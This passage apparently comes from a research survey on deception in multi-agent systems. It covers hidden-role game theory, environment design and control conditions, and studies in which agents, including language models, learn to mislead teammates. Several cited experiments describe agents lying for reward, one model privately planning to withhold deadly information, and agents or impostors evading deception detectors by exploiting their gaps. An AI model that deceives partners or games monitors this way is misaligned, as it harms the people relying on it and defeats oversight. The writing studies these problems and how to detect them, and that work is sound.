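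Carminati and colleagues have a limit of one half, compared with one third for unsigned messages, because they assume a broadcast channel. On such a channel, a traitorous commander can't send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to another, so the impossibility argument for three generals no longer applies. The limit is still one half because deceivers may refuse to cooperate, so the honest players must be able to recover a shared secret by themselves. If there are as many deceivers as honest players, the deceivers can recover it too, and it is no longer secret. When fewer than a third of the players are deceivers, the team doesn't need the broadcast channel.

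When between one third and one half of the players are deceivers, the team can still compute some functions without a broadcast channel. *Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* (2021) covers functions for which a small enough group of players could force a particular result anyway. With three players, one example is the question "Has anyone seen a landslide?", since any one player can make the answer yes. A deceiver can raise a false alarm, but could do so even with a trusted mediator.

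With the simulated mediator in place, Carminati and colleagues prove that a computer can find the value of a hidden-role game in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. The theorem has four conditions:

- The number of players is fixed.
- Each pair of players has a private channel, in addition to the public one. Messages on every channel arrive on time and carry their sender's name.
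- Deceivers make up strictly less than half of the players.
- The deceivers are coordinated, as if one person controlled them all and knew everything that each of them knows.

If the original game has $|H|$ positions and at most $k$ deceivers, the game between mediator and adversary may have up to $|H|^{k+1}$ positions, so the exponent still rises with the number of deceivers.

Coordination among the deceivers makes the team's best strategy easier to calculate, but it doesn't raise the team's score. If the deceivers can't coordinate, the team may gain by telling each of them something different, and the best way to do so is hard to work out. The team can always fall back on the strategy for coordinated deceivers, which guarantees at least the same score against uncoordinated ones. If either the private channels or the coordination is missing, finding the value becomes at least as hard as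 a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

Players can create private channels over a public one by using public-key encryption, as long as nobody can break it. Carminati and colleagues treat the two cases separately because they allow the deceivers unlimited computing power. A team of ordinary programs on a public channel could therefore meet the second condition in practice.

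### Why the deceivers must know the protocol

All these guarantees assume that the deceivers know the team's protocol. Otherwise, the team could unmask them with a secret password. If all the team members broadcast the same random forty-bit string at the same moment in the first round, a deceiver has about one chance in a trillion of guessing it. Carminati and colleagues prove that, in any hidden-role game with private communication, a team with such a password would do as well as if the roles had been public from the start.

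The same thing could happen by accident in an experiment. A team that trains together against scripted deceivers might develop a habit, such as an unusual opening phrase, that the deceivers never imitate. Its members would recognise one another without examining anybody's claims, and their high score would collapse once a deceiver copied the phrase. A fair test needs deceivers who know the team's protocol or who train against the finished team.

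Shared information can expose a deceiver even without a prearranged password. In another example from Carminati and colleagues, three players receive role cards, two for the team and one for the deceiver. After some discussion they elect one player, and the team wins if that player is on the team. If the two team cards are identical, the deceiver can claim to hold one of them, and the team can do no better than elect someone at random and win two times in three. But if one team card is marked X and the other Y, the team can win every time by having everyone announce their mark. If the deceiver announces X or Y, two players give the same mark, and the third must be honest and can be elected. If the deceiver announces anything else, the others know who it is and can elect either honest player. A designer who numbers the agents' role descriptions for convenience might therefore make the game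 much easier for the team without noticing.

### What hidden roles cost a team

Carminati and colleagues measure the damage from secrecy by the price of hidden roles, the team's score when everyone knows the roles divided by its score when they are hidden. Consider games that the team would always win if the roles were public. The team can guess who its members are and play as though the guess were right. If the most likely assignment of roles has probability $p$, this wins at least a share $p$ of the time, so the price is never more than $1/p$. It can be that high, for example in a game that the team wins only if every member correctly names all the deceivers. With $n$ players and $k$ deceivers chosen at random, the highest possible price is

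$$\frac{1}{p} = \binom{n}{k},$$

which is 10 for five players with two deceivers. For four scouts with one deceiver it is 4, but the landslide example has a price of only 1, because the driver can always find the open road without knowing the roles in advance.

The board game Avalon falls between these extremes. In the five-player version, three players form the team and two are deceivers who know each other. The players choose groups to go on up to five missions, and a deceiver who is sent on a mission can secretly make it fail. The team needs three successes. In most versions, one team member, Merlin, knows from the start who the deceivers are. But if three missions succeed, the deceivers can guess who Merlin is, and they win if they are right. Merlin therefore has to share this knowledge without being identified.

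Five-player Avalon has at least $10^{56}$ situations in which a player might have to choose. Carminati and colleagues reduced the game tree to about $10^8$ positions or fewer without changing the result, and solved several versions exactly. The table gives the team's chance of winning when both sides play optimally. Mordred is a deceiver whom Merlin can't see. Percival is a team member who sees Merlin and a deceiver called Morgana but can't tell which is which.

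| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 0.558 | too large to solve |

The first two values for five players are easy to understand. The team gets three attempts at a three-person mission, and it wins the game if one of these groups contains no deceiver. Without special roles, it cannot tell the ten possible groups apart, so it wins three times in ten. With Merlin, up to three players may tell the mediator they are Merlin, and each names three supposedly honest players. One of these groups must be right, and the team can try all three, so it always completes its missions. The deceivers must then guess which of the three honest players is Merlin. Merlin's knowledge lowers the price of hidden roles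 from 3.3 to 1.5.

With two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about who the deceivers are. One might expect the team to win $0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$ of the time, but it wins 0.278, because the Merlin card is unique and works like the marked cards in the election game. Suppose only the real Merlin claims the role. The mediator then knows one honest player, which leaves six possible groups and three attempts. The first attempt is right with probability $1/6$, and the deceivers then have a one-in-three chance of naming Merlin. The second or third is right with probability $1/3$, but by then the deceivers have narrowed Merlin down to two players. The team wins with probability

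$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{18} \approx 0.278.$$

These values depend on private channels and a simulated mediator, so they aren't a fair standard for people who talk openly around a table or for language models that play in ordinary speech. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) studies such models, mostly in the five-player version with Merlin.

### How many mafiosi make a fair game?

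In the game Mafia, the players vote each day to eliminate somebody, whose role then becomes public, and each night the mafiosi secretly eliminate a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate every mafioso, and the mafia wins if it eliminates every citizen. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) found in *Mafia* that citizens in the basic game can do no better than eliminate a player at random, because the mafiosi can follow any cleverer strategy too and pass as citizens until they have a majority. To choose at random, every player announces a number at the same moment. The players add up the numbers and divide by the number of players, and the remainder determines whom they vote out. The result is random as long as one player picks a number at random, and the citizens can enforce it while they are in the majority.

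With $R$ players, the two sides have comparable chances when there are on the order of $\sqrt{R}$ mafiosi. In simulations, the mafia won half the games when it had about $0.643\sqrt{R}$ members, or 64 in a town of 10,000. Each mafioso has a roughly $1/\sqrt{R}$ chance of surviving every vote, so the mafia needs about $\sqrt{R}$ members for one to be likely to reach the end. Yao (2008) objected in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* that the theorem of Braverman and colleagues doesn't support the square-root conclusion, but Yao's counterexample uses bounds that change with $R$, which the theorem doesn't allow.

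In small games, adding a citizen can raise the mafia's chances. Migdał (2010) calculated the exact probabilities in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*. A lone mafioso among four players survives the first vote with probability $3/4$ and then eliminates a citizen at night. A coin toss decides between the last two players, so the mafia wins with probability 0.375. A fifth player raises this to $4/5 \times 2/3 = 0.533$, because the citizens still get only two votes and each vote includes one more innocent player they could eliminate by mistake. Even with nine players, the mafia wins with probability 0.406. Adding one honest agent to an experiment with similar rounds may therefore make the game harder for the team.

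A detective is a citizen who secretly learns one player's role each round. With one detective in a large town, the mafia must be a fixed share of the population for the sides to be evenly matched. The citizens still have a real chance against a mafia of about 2% of the players, which would almost certainly win in a large enough town without a detective. With enough detectives, the citizens will almost certainly beat any mafia whose share of the town is below half by a fixed margin.

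The detective helps the town most by identifying honest players. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues propose, the detective checks people at random for a while, then sends each confirmed citizen an encrypted list of the other confirmed citizens. The detective then asks the town to vote the detective out, which reveals the role and proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can now coordinate in secret, as the mafiosi already do. They choose targets from outside the list and vote for them together in an anonymous ballot, while the other citizens abstain.

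### Cryptography or conversation?

Carminati and colleagues expect optimal communication in hidden-role games to look more like a cryptographic protocol than natural language. Their solution of Avalon supports this. Players exchange shares that look like random numbers, and the simulated mediator chooses every mission. The public votes don't change its choices, because the team members all vote as it recommends and outnumber the deceivers. Nobody gains anything by making a speech. In Mafia without detectives, the best discussion for the citizens is to announce numbers and add them up.

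Rewarding agents for winning such games is therefore not a reliable way to teach them natural dialogue. If agents can exchange long private messages and train together, the reward favours codes over arguments. Agents may not discover secure computation by trial and error, and language models start out with a strong habit of ordinary speech, but the reward gives them no incentive to keep that habit if a code wins more often. Allowing only public speech would remove the private channels, provided the agents couldn't encrypt their messages. Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners, including people, would help more, because strangers share no code and have to use a language they all know.

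Much less is known about the best strategy when all communication is public. Carminati and colleagues don't know whether a computer could find it in finite time, a question they consider particularly important because people usually play this way. Some good strategies don't need cryptography. Braverman and colleagues describe a detective who waits until more than half of the surviving players are confirmed citizens, then publishes their names and accepts elimination to prove the claim. The named citizens can then outvote everyone else. This is less reliable than the encrypted version, because even a mafia of the order of $\sqrt{R}$ has some chance of eliminating the detective before the list is ready.

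The theory also assumes that deceivers imitate honest players perfectly. As Migdał remarks, nobody in the mathematical game turns red when accused. Real deceivers may contradict themselves or know something they shouldn't, and a well-chosen question can reveal this. Conversation is therefore most useful against deceivers who make mistakes. An agent that learns to question deceivers may gain little from it once they have learned to answer like honest players.

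## How can an environment make communication necessary and deception detectable?

A team has reason to check its members' reports only if it needs them, and checking helps only if lies leave evidence. Both conditions depend on how the designer sets up the environment.

### Dividing the information

A designer can check that a task requires communication by running it twice without messages, once with each agent holding only its own information and once with a single agent holding all of it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes how this check was used to build HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. In one, four agents choose between three places of shelter. The facts they all know favour the wrong places, and each agent also holds one fact of its own, such as that a dam upstream is about to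 release water. A language model wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 in which agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own information. The two-roads example passes a similar test, because the driver is right half the time without any reports and always right with all the scouts' observations.

Agents can communicate too little even when a task requires it. Across 15 models, groups with no deceiver chose correctly only 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The groups mostly settled on what every member already knew. If researchers added a deceiver and compared the result with 80.7%, they would blame the deceiver for failures that also occur in honest groups.

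Pittaras (2022), in *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal*, forces agents to communicate by hiding their own surroundings from them. Each agent has a gridworld, a small board of squares on which only that agent can collect food. It can see the food on every board except its own, so it depends on the others to tell it where to search. A round runs as follows:

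1. The remaining food lands on random squares across all the boards.
2. The agents act in random order. Each sends every other agent a message about where the food is on that agent's board, and searches one square of its own.
3. An agent that finds food eats it and collects a reward. One that finds none grows hungrier, and hunger adds random noise to its messages.

The game ends when no food is left. An agent can benefit from lying because food that a misled agent fails to find may appear on the liar's board in the next round. Hunger limits this benefit because a misled agent that starves can no longer give the liar clear directions.

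Pittaras trained one agent, Alice, on five-square boards against a partner, Bob, whose messages were always truthful. Over 100,000 steps, Alice increasingly directed Bob to empty squares and came to collect more reward than he did. Pittaras then trained a neural network to recognise these misleading messages from records of hunger, rewards and past messages. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed lies and false accusations, was 68.35%, compared with 49.36% for a simple probabilistic baseline. When Pittaras used the detector's output as a penalty during training, agents learned to bring their betrayal scores close to zero, apparently by exploiting gaps in what the detector measured.

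With two agents, Bob has no second report to compare with Alice's. Finding an empty square doesn't prove that she lied, because hunger can garble an honest message. With three agents, two would see each board, and some lies would produce contradictions before anybody searched. Pittaras's measure of betrayal counts any message that Alice meant to point to an empty square, so it includes random messages from an agent that has not yet learned to communicate. The increase in this measure during training is better evidence of deception, since an agent that was only learning to give directions would make fewer such errors over time.

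### Does depending on each other teach agents to tell the truth?

A post on an online forum proposed training language models to be truthful by giving each of them part of the information and rewarding them only when they combine all of it, so that no model would gain by misleading another. Someone replied that this rewards the models for getting the answer, such as a password they have to piece together, and not for telling the truth. They might cooperate in training because cooperation is rewarded, and deceive people later if deception were rewarded more.

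A reward for team success doesn't measure whether messages are true. If a driver and its scouts agreed on a code in which "north" meant the south road, their messages would be false in ordinary English, but the team could still earn the full reward. The designer could reward true statements directly, but only where the designer knows the truth. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) study the harder problem of training a system to report its beliefs honestly about things that people can't observe. Still, rewarding the team's success removes one motive for lying and gives models practice in sharing what they know. To find out whether the habit lasts, a designer would need to test the models in episodes where lying earns more reward.

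### How much should observations overlap?

In their story-fragment experiment, Yan and colleagues required the agents' observations to be sufficient when combined and to overlap, so that agents could check one another. The amount of overlap determines how many lies a receiver can detect or correct. Suppose that between any two possible situations, the honest reports of at least $d$ scouts would differ. The driver can then detect up to $d-1$ false reports in a single round, and can work out the truth despite up to $(d-1)/2$ of them.

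In the landslide example, $d$ is 3, so the driver can work out the truth despite one lie. If each scout watched only one stretch, $d$ would be 2. A deceiver could then answer a true report of a landslide on the north road with a false report of one on the south road. The driver would know that one report was false, but not which.

A receiver may not notice deception if its information doesn't overlap with the sender's. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which one agent learns the true values of several targets and reports them to a second agent, which chooses first. The first agent takes from what is left, so it gains by making good targets look poor. It misreported 56.2% of the values on average.

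Overlapping views can also help separate liars from honest agents who make mistakes. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), five drones with overlapping views map a set of obstacles. One drone lies about its position and what it sees, and another is honest but slightly inaccurate. The checks between drones tolerate small errors, so large contradictions reduce trust more. In the round the paper illustrates, trust in the liar fell below 0.1 by the second step, while trust in the inaccurate drone settled at 0.46 and trust in the other three stayed near 0.9.

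Too much overlap makes communication unnecessary again. If every member of a team can see everything, each can act alone.

### What the deceiver wants and knows

A deceiver who doesn't know the truth may help by accident. A scout who sees two clear stretches can't tell which road is blocked, so a false alarm from that scout points the driver to the open road half the time. Designers therefore often give the deceiver extra knowledge. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one of four players knows which of four rooms is deadly. In one run, this player noted in its private thoughts that whoever took the deadly room would die, then publicly proposed that everyone take a different room without mentioning the danger.

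The reward affects how much a deceiver says as well as whether it lies. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* reports that agents with competing goals sent deceptive messages less often than agents with the same goal (21.65% of messages compared with 28.65%), but also withdrew from communication and hoarded resources. In most rounds where agents planned to deceive, they relied on silence and sent no deceptive messages. A designer who wants to study false messages should therefore require every agent to report, and a designer who allows silence should count omissions as well as lies.

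*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) records each agent's private intention, public announcement and final action separately, to tell a planned lie from a change of mind. Separate records are unnecessary if the deceiver follows a script, but a scripted deceiver can't adapt when the team learns its habits.

### Who hears whom, and when?

Private messages let a deceiver tell each receiver something different, as the traitorous commander did. Receivers can track each sender's reliability only if the channel is authenticated, whether messages are public or private.

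Timing also affects how easy deception is to detect. A deceiver who reports after the other scouts can fit a lie to what they have said, but has to guess if all the scouts report at once. *SMAC-Talk* (Sol and Najjaran, 2026) adapts the video game StarCraft so that language models control the soldiers. Each soldier hears only the allies it can see, one step after they speak. An enemy may have moved by then, so an honest warning can be out of date, which gives a deceiver an excuse for a false one.

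What agents know about the network can matter more than the network itself. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play a hunting game in which choosing "stag" pays most, but only if all four choose it. In a star-shaped network, one central player hears everyone and the others hear only the centre. Without any deceiver, players told about this restriction chose "stag" 24% of the time, compared with 88% for players who were not told. The second group's instructions also left out the number of players, which may explain part of the difference, because cooperation also rose with those instructions, from 82% to 100%, in the network where everyone heard everyone.

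### Exclusion, repetition and the number of deceivers

Detecting a deceiver helps a team that can exclude suspects, but a mistaken exclusion removes an honest member. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested this with four language-model agents who discuss and vote on chess moves. Results were the median position at the end of 20 games, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An honest team finished 198 ahead of its opponent, and a team with a skilled deceiver finished 284.5 behind. When a separate detector silently expelled suspects, the team finished 262 ahead. The detector caught the deceiver in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and expelled an honest agent only once.

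A false claim can continue to influence agents after the deceiver is gone. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the deceiver gave a single false account and then left. After three rounds of discussion, 273 of the 480 remaining agents still referred to that account, and 197 accepted its conclusion. A designer who wants excluding deceivers to work should let agents trace a claim to its first source.

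Agents that meet repeatedly have a reason to test one another if they later find out who was right. In 15 scenarios from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), the best first step was to accept a worse immediate result to learn how reliable a partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in all 15, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in none. If agents meet only once, a receiver has no record of the sender's past reports, but it can still look for contradictions between reports.

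There must be few enough deceivers that the honest members can still succeed. In the game that El Mir and colleagues used, a single player who always chooses "hare" makes group success impossible, so the group's score doesn't measure how well the others responded. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which three of five players had to choose "stag". A program reversed some players' choices, both in the public record and in the game itself. With four players' choices reversed, the group succeeded in 12.3% of rounds, but it would have succeeded in 77.8% with the players' original choices. Most of the damage therefore came directly from the reversals, not from players losing trust.

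### The control conditions

To measure what deception does to a team, an experiment needs several versions of the same task.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No channel | What agents achieve without messages |
| Honest channel | How much true messages help |
| Silent deceiver | The cost of losing one member's information |
| Unannounced deceiver | The cost of false messages when nobody expects them |
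| Announced deceiver | Whether a warning helps |
| Warning without a deceiver | The cost of suspicion |

The number of agents should be the same in every condition. SMAC-Talk has versions with no channel, an honest channel, an announced deceiver and an unannounced one. But the deceiver is an additional soldier who moves and talks without fighting, so Sol and Najjaran warn against comparing the versions that include it with those that don't. Adding a silent soldier who also doesn't fight to the versions without a deceiver would make the comparison fair. Ideally, the conditions should also share starting situations, as they do in Yan and colleagues' paired runs. Liu and colleagues had no fully honest runs for their groups of three and five, so they can't tell how much even the lowest level of corruption changed the players' choices.

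A silent deceiver is an important control because a liar harms the team both by withholding the truth and by supplying a falsehood. Yan and colleagues separated these effects by replacing the key witness's account with an empty placeholder. The remaining agents still found the truth in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). When the same witness instead gave a false account and then left, this rate fell by 46.67 percentage points, so the falsehood itself caused almost all the harm.

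The chess experiment shows why a warning about impostors also needs to be tested on teams without one. Telling the agents that one of them might be an impostor, when none was, reduced the team's final advantage from 198 centipawns to 46.5. Agents accused one another, and some accused themselves. Against the skilled deceiver, the same warning turned a deficit of 284.5 centipawns into an advantage of 145, so an experiment with only those teams would have missed the harm.

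Le Mercier and colleagues also replaced one agent with a weak but honest chess player. The team finished 91 ahead, which was not significantly different from the all-strong team's result, so poor advice alone doesn't explain the damage the deceiver did.

Two calculated scores make the results easier to interpret. The naive baseline is the score of a receiver who trusts every message, and the oracle baseline is the score of one who excludes the deceiver as soon as it can be identified. The team's position between them is

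$$\frac{\text{team's score} - \text{naive score}}{\text{oracle score} - \text{naive score}},$$

which is 0 for a team that does no better than trusting everyone and 1 for a team that does as well as the oracle. If the two baselines are almost equal, the environment can't measure how well agents deal with deception.

### Shortcuts and how to test for them

Agents can score well, or appear to resist deception, without judging anyone's claims. The easiest way to do this is to ignore every message. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), agents find their way through a simulated New York while others try to mislead them. In the 51 episodes where an agent's main failing was being too cautious to accept advice, it was never misled, but it never reached its destination. Designers should therefore report success alongside resistance to lies.

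Comparing scores with and without a channel is a useful first test, but *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that it isn't conclusive. The channel adds capacity to the agents' networks, which may help them learn even if they never use it to communicate. Informative messages aren't proof of communication either. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* describes agents that ignored each other's messages, even though the messages revealed what the sender was about to do. A more direct test is to change one message and nothing else, then check whether the receiver acts differently.

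Another shortcut is a secret handshake, such as a shared password or opening phrase. To test for one, a designer can train several teams separately and then mix their members. If honest agents do much worse with strangers than with their original teammates, the team was relying on private conventions. The designer should also train new deceivers against the finished team. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) addresses private conventions during training by randomising the channel so that agents can't depend on one fixed code.

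Agents may also recognise the deceiver by its style or position. A simple detector based on pairs of neighbouring words at first identified the chess impostors with an F1 score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.02 after the impostors evolved to avoid detection. In SMAC-Talk, soldiers could in principle identify the deceiver by its failure to fight, without judging its messages.

Shuffling names, positions, speaking order and message formats between episodes tests whether detection relies on these cues, since it will get worse if it does. *Four Bridges* gives players and rooms random names. Yan and colleagues tell agents not to draw conclusions from names, order or format, but shuffling is safer because it works even if agents ignore the instruction.

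### An illustrative environment

The following version of the two-roads problem combines these choices. It is an illustration, and its scores come from calculation, not from an experiment.

| Feature | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agents | One driver and four scouts, one of whom is the deceiver |
| Length | 20 trips with the same roles and a new random landslide each time |
| Overlap | Each scout sees two of the four stretches, and two scouts see each stretch |
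| Channel | The driver calls two scouts on each trip, knows who is speaking, and hears both at once |
| Exclusion | The driver can stop calling a scout |
| Feedback | Everyone learns after each trip where the landslide was |
| Deceiver's knowledge | The exact position of the landslide |
| Lie rate | 50%, at random; each lie is a report of a landslide on the stretch of open road that the deceiver watches |
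| Rewards | 1 for the driver and each honest scout when the driver takes the open road; 1 for the deceiver when the driver doesn't |
| Runs | 200 episodes per condition, with the same landslides and roles |

The naive driver calls two randomly chosen scouts and avoids any road where either reports a landslide. If the scouts name different roads, the driver tosses a coin. If both report clear road, the landslide must be on the one stretch neither can see. Two honest scouts therefore always lead the driver to the open road.

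The driver calls the deceiver on half of the trips, and the deceiver lies on half of those, so the driver hears a lie on a quarter of all trips. In half of those cases, the other scout has seen only clear road, and the driver believes the false alarm. In the rest, the other scout reports the real landslide, and the driver decides by coin flip. A lie therefore sends the driver the wrong way three times in four. At 20 points per wrong choice, lies make the driver lose an average of $20 \times 1/4 \times 3/4 = 3.75$ points per trip.

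The oracle driver behaves the same way until the first lie, which the feedback exposes after the trip, and then never calls that scout again. This limits the expected loss to about 0.75 points. In the silent control, the deceiver doesn't answer when it would have lied, which leaves the driver with one honest report. That report is enough to determine the right turn half the time, and the driver guesses otherwise, so each silence causes a wrong turn only one time in four.

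| Condition | Expected score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No channel | 10 |
| Honest channel | 20 |
| Silent deceiver, naive driver | 18.75 |
| Lying deceiver, naive driver | 16.25 |
| Lying deceiver, oracle driver | 19.25 |

On the same trips, lies reduce the naive driver's score three times as much as silence does. A trained driver who scored 18.25 would be two thirds of the way from the naive baseline to the oracle. With 200 episodes, the standard error of the naive score is about 0.12 points, small enough to tell these conditions apart. The designer would run the deceiver with and without a warning to the driver, and would also give the warning to an honest team.

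The score alone doesn't show how the driver reached it, so the experiment needs three more measures:

- After each trip, the driver privately gives the probability that each scout is the deceiver. A driver who has learned nothing would give each scout 25%.
- The designer records how often the driver stops calling an honest scout, including in a version where one honest scout makes mistakes on a tenth of the trips.
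- The designer replays some trips with one report changed and counts how often the driver chooses a different road.

Between episodes, the scouts' names and order change at random. In the final tests, the driver works with honest scouts from other teams and faces deceivers trained against its finished policy. The trained deceivers matter because the scripted deceiver raises false alarms but never falsely reports that a stretch is clear. A driver trained only against this script could learn to trust every report of clear road, and a deceiver trained against that driver would learn to exploit that trust.

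Every trip is worth the same, so a deceiver gains little by waiting if the driver will exclude it after one lie. To study patient deceivers, the designer could make a few trips worth five points and announce them in advance.

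## Do agents learn to lie when lying pays?

The scripted deceiver in the two-roads environment lies because its author programmed it to. An agent can also learn to lie with only its own score to guide it, as one of Pittaras's agents did in a game where sending its partner to an empty square could leave more food for itself. But a motive to lie isn't always enough, because the agent also has to discover that its messages change what others do. Some training methods make this discovery much easier than others.

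### Hiding a message and hiding a target

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a two-dimensional world of moving particles and landmarks. Two of their tasks reward a team for hiding information from an adversary.

In the covert communication task, Alice has to get one of two messages to Bob while Eve listens. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve doesn't have. They gain when Bob reconstructs the message and lose when Eve does, so Alice should use the key to scramble it. In the physical deception task, two team members and an adversary move around two landmarks, and only the team knows which one is the target. The team's reward rises as its nearest member approaches the target and falls as the adversary does. There are no messages, so the adversary can only watch where the others go.

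When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents' behavior changes. Lowe and colleagues addressed this by giving each agent a critic, a network that estimates future reward and receives every agent's observations and actions during training. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone. With this method, Bob recovered the message 96.5% of the time and Eve 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Alice and Bob trained with an older method that lacked this shared information, against the same kind of Eve, Bob recovered it 65.3% of the time and Eve 64.3%, so Alice's messages were almost as readable to Eve as to Bob.

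The same thing happened with the landmarks. Team members trained with the new critic spread out to cover both and reached the target in 94.4% of episodes, while the adversary reached it in 39.2%. With the older method, one member tended to head straight for the target and the adversary followed, reaching it in 59.0% of episodes. The rewards were identical, so the difference came from the training method.

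Neither task involves a false message. Eve receives a message she can't decode, and an adversary that sees both landmarks covered has no reason to favor either as the target. The agents keep information from the adversary in both tasks, but they don't lead it to a false conclusion.

### One self-interested agent in a trusting team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave their agents a channel on which false messages could increase the sender's reward. In the main task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which 40% of the cells are obstacles. An agent earns 1 point for entering a cell that no agent has visited. Each agent sees only its surroundings and its own past route, so the agents need to tell one another which cells they have covered.

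A message here is a list of numbers. Each agent's neural network turns what the agent observes into a list, which the agent sends to every other agent within range. The receiver's network combines the lists, including information relayed through other agents, and uses the result to choose a move. Engineers call this design a graph neural network because the agents and the links between them form a graph.

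The experiment has three stages. The agents first train as a team, with updates that raise the sum of everyone's scores. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replace one of them with a self-interested agent, which trains to raise only its own score while the team's networks stay frozen. Finally, the team resumes training. In the second stage, the self-interested agent $n$ changes its network in the direction

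$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\right].$$

Here $\theta^n$ is the set of adjustable numbers in agent $n$'s network, $\pi^j(a^j \mid z)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes the action it took, given what all the agents observe, and $A^n(s)$ is how much better than expected the outcome was for agent $n$. The sum runs over every agent. If a teammate's move turned out well for the self-interested agent, the update makes that move more likely in future. It can do this only by changing the messages the self-interested agent sends.

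Although the agent isn't explicitly rewarded for lying, the training method calculates how to change each message to steer the other agents. An agent that learned by plain trial and error would have to discover this by chance. The experiment's conditions are therefore unusually favorable to manipulation, because the agent has an incentive to manipulate, the training method easily finds ways to do it, and the listeners can't adapt.

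The table gives the average score per agent over 100 test episodes. In split coverage, agents start in the left half of the grid and earn points only for covering cells in the right half. In path planning, 16 agents cross a small warehouse, and each earns a point for every step it spends at its own goal.

| Task | Who | No self-interested agent | It sends messages | It is silent | After the team retrains |
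|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested agent | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested agent | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested agent | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

In the coverage task, messages raised the self-interested agent's score from 45.5 to 103.7, while the team's average fell from 67.1 to 45.6. The team's loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Six cooperating agents averaging 67.1 points would have covered 403 cells, but the grid has only about 346 free cells, and each scores only once. The 67.1 makes sense if it is the total divided by five instead of six, in which case the true average was about 56. The split-coverage figure has the same problem. Comparing the versions with and without messages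 avoids it, and messages still lower the team's score by 13 points per agent.

The agents covered about 338 cells in total when the self-interested agent was silent and 332 when it talked, so its messages moved points from the team to itself without making the group much worse at exploring. In path planning, however, agents block one another's way, so the 15 team members together lost about 14 points for every point that the self-interested agent gained by talking.

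To interpret the agents' messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the honest agents. The decoder learned to reconstruct an agent's map of covered cells from the list of numbers the agent sent. It produced roughly the true maps from honest agents' messages, but false maps from the self-interested agent's messages. In path planning, the self-interested agent sent a false goal.

A wrong map alone doesn't prove a lie, because a decoder trained only on honest messages might turn any unfamiliar code into nonsense. The test is how the frozen teammates, which had also learned only the honest code, interpreted the messages. A second decoder, applied to the teammates' own networks after the messages arrived, showed that their representation of the covered area had become wrong too.

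The effect disappeared when there was nothing to compete for. Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other, but left the radio links between them intact. Each side then scored the same whether or not the self-interested agent could send messages. Manipulation therefore required competition for the same cells as well as indifference to the team's score.

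### Did the team learn to judge what it heard?

When the team resumed training, its score rose to 60.8 and the self-interested agent's fell to 32.9, less than it had earned without communicating. The team may have learned to detect lies, but a simpler strategy could also have produced these scores.

In split coverage, the retrained team was probably still using messages. It scored 50.8, compared with 52.9 for a cooperative team with a channel and 38.9 for one without, although the extra training may also have helped. In plain coverage, the team could have stopped using messages with little loss in score, since a cooperative team scored 67.1 with a channel and 63.2 without one.

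The team could also have learned to recognise the liar's messages without assessing what they claimed. Receivers add or average the incoming lists before processing them, so they can't easily track which agent sent what. But the self-interested agent's training didn't require its lists to resemble honest ones, and Blumenkamp and Prorok found that it encoded its observations differently from the team. If its lists contained combinations of numbers that no honest agent ever sent, the team only had to learn to discount those combinations. That defence would stop working if the liar learned to send lists that resembled honest ones.

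Researchers could separate these explanations by feeding a false map through the honest agents' own encoder, so that the false message is encoded in the same way as an honest one. It should fool a team that has only learned to recognise the liar's encoding, but not a team that judges content. Blumenkamp and Prorok didn't try this or train a new self-interested agent against the retrained team, and they left training both sides at once to future work. Their result shows that a team can adapt to one fixed liar, but not that it has learned to detect lies.

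### Rewarding the deception itself

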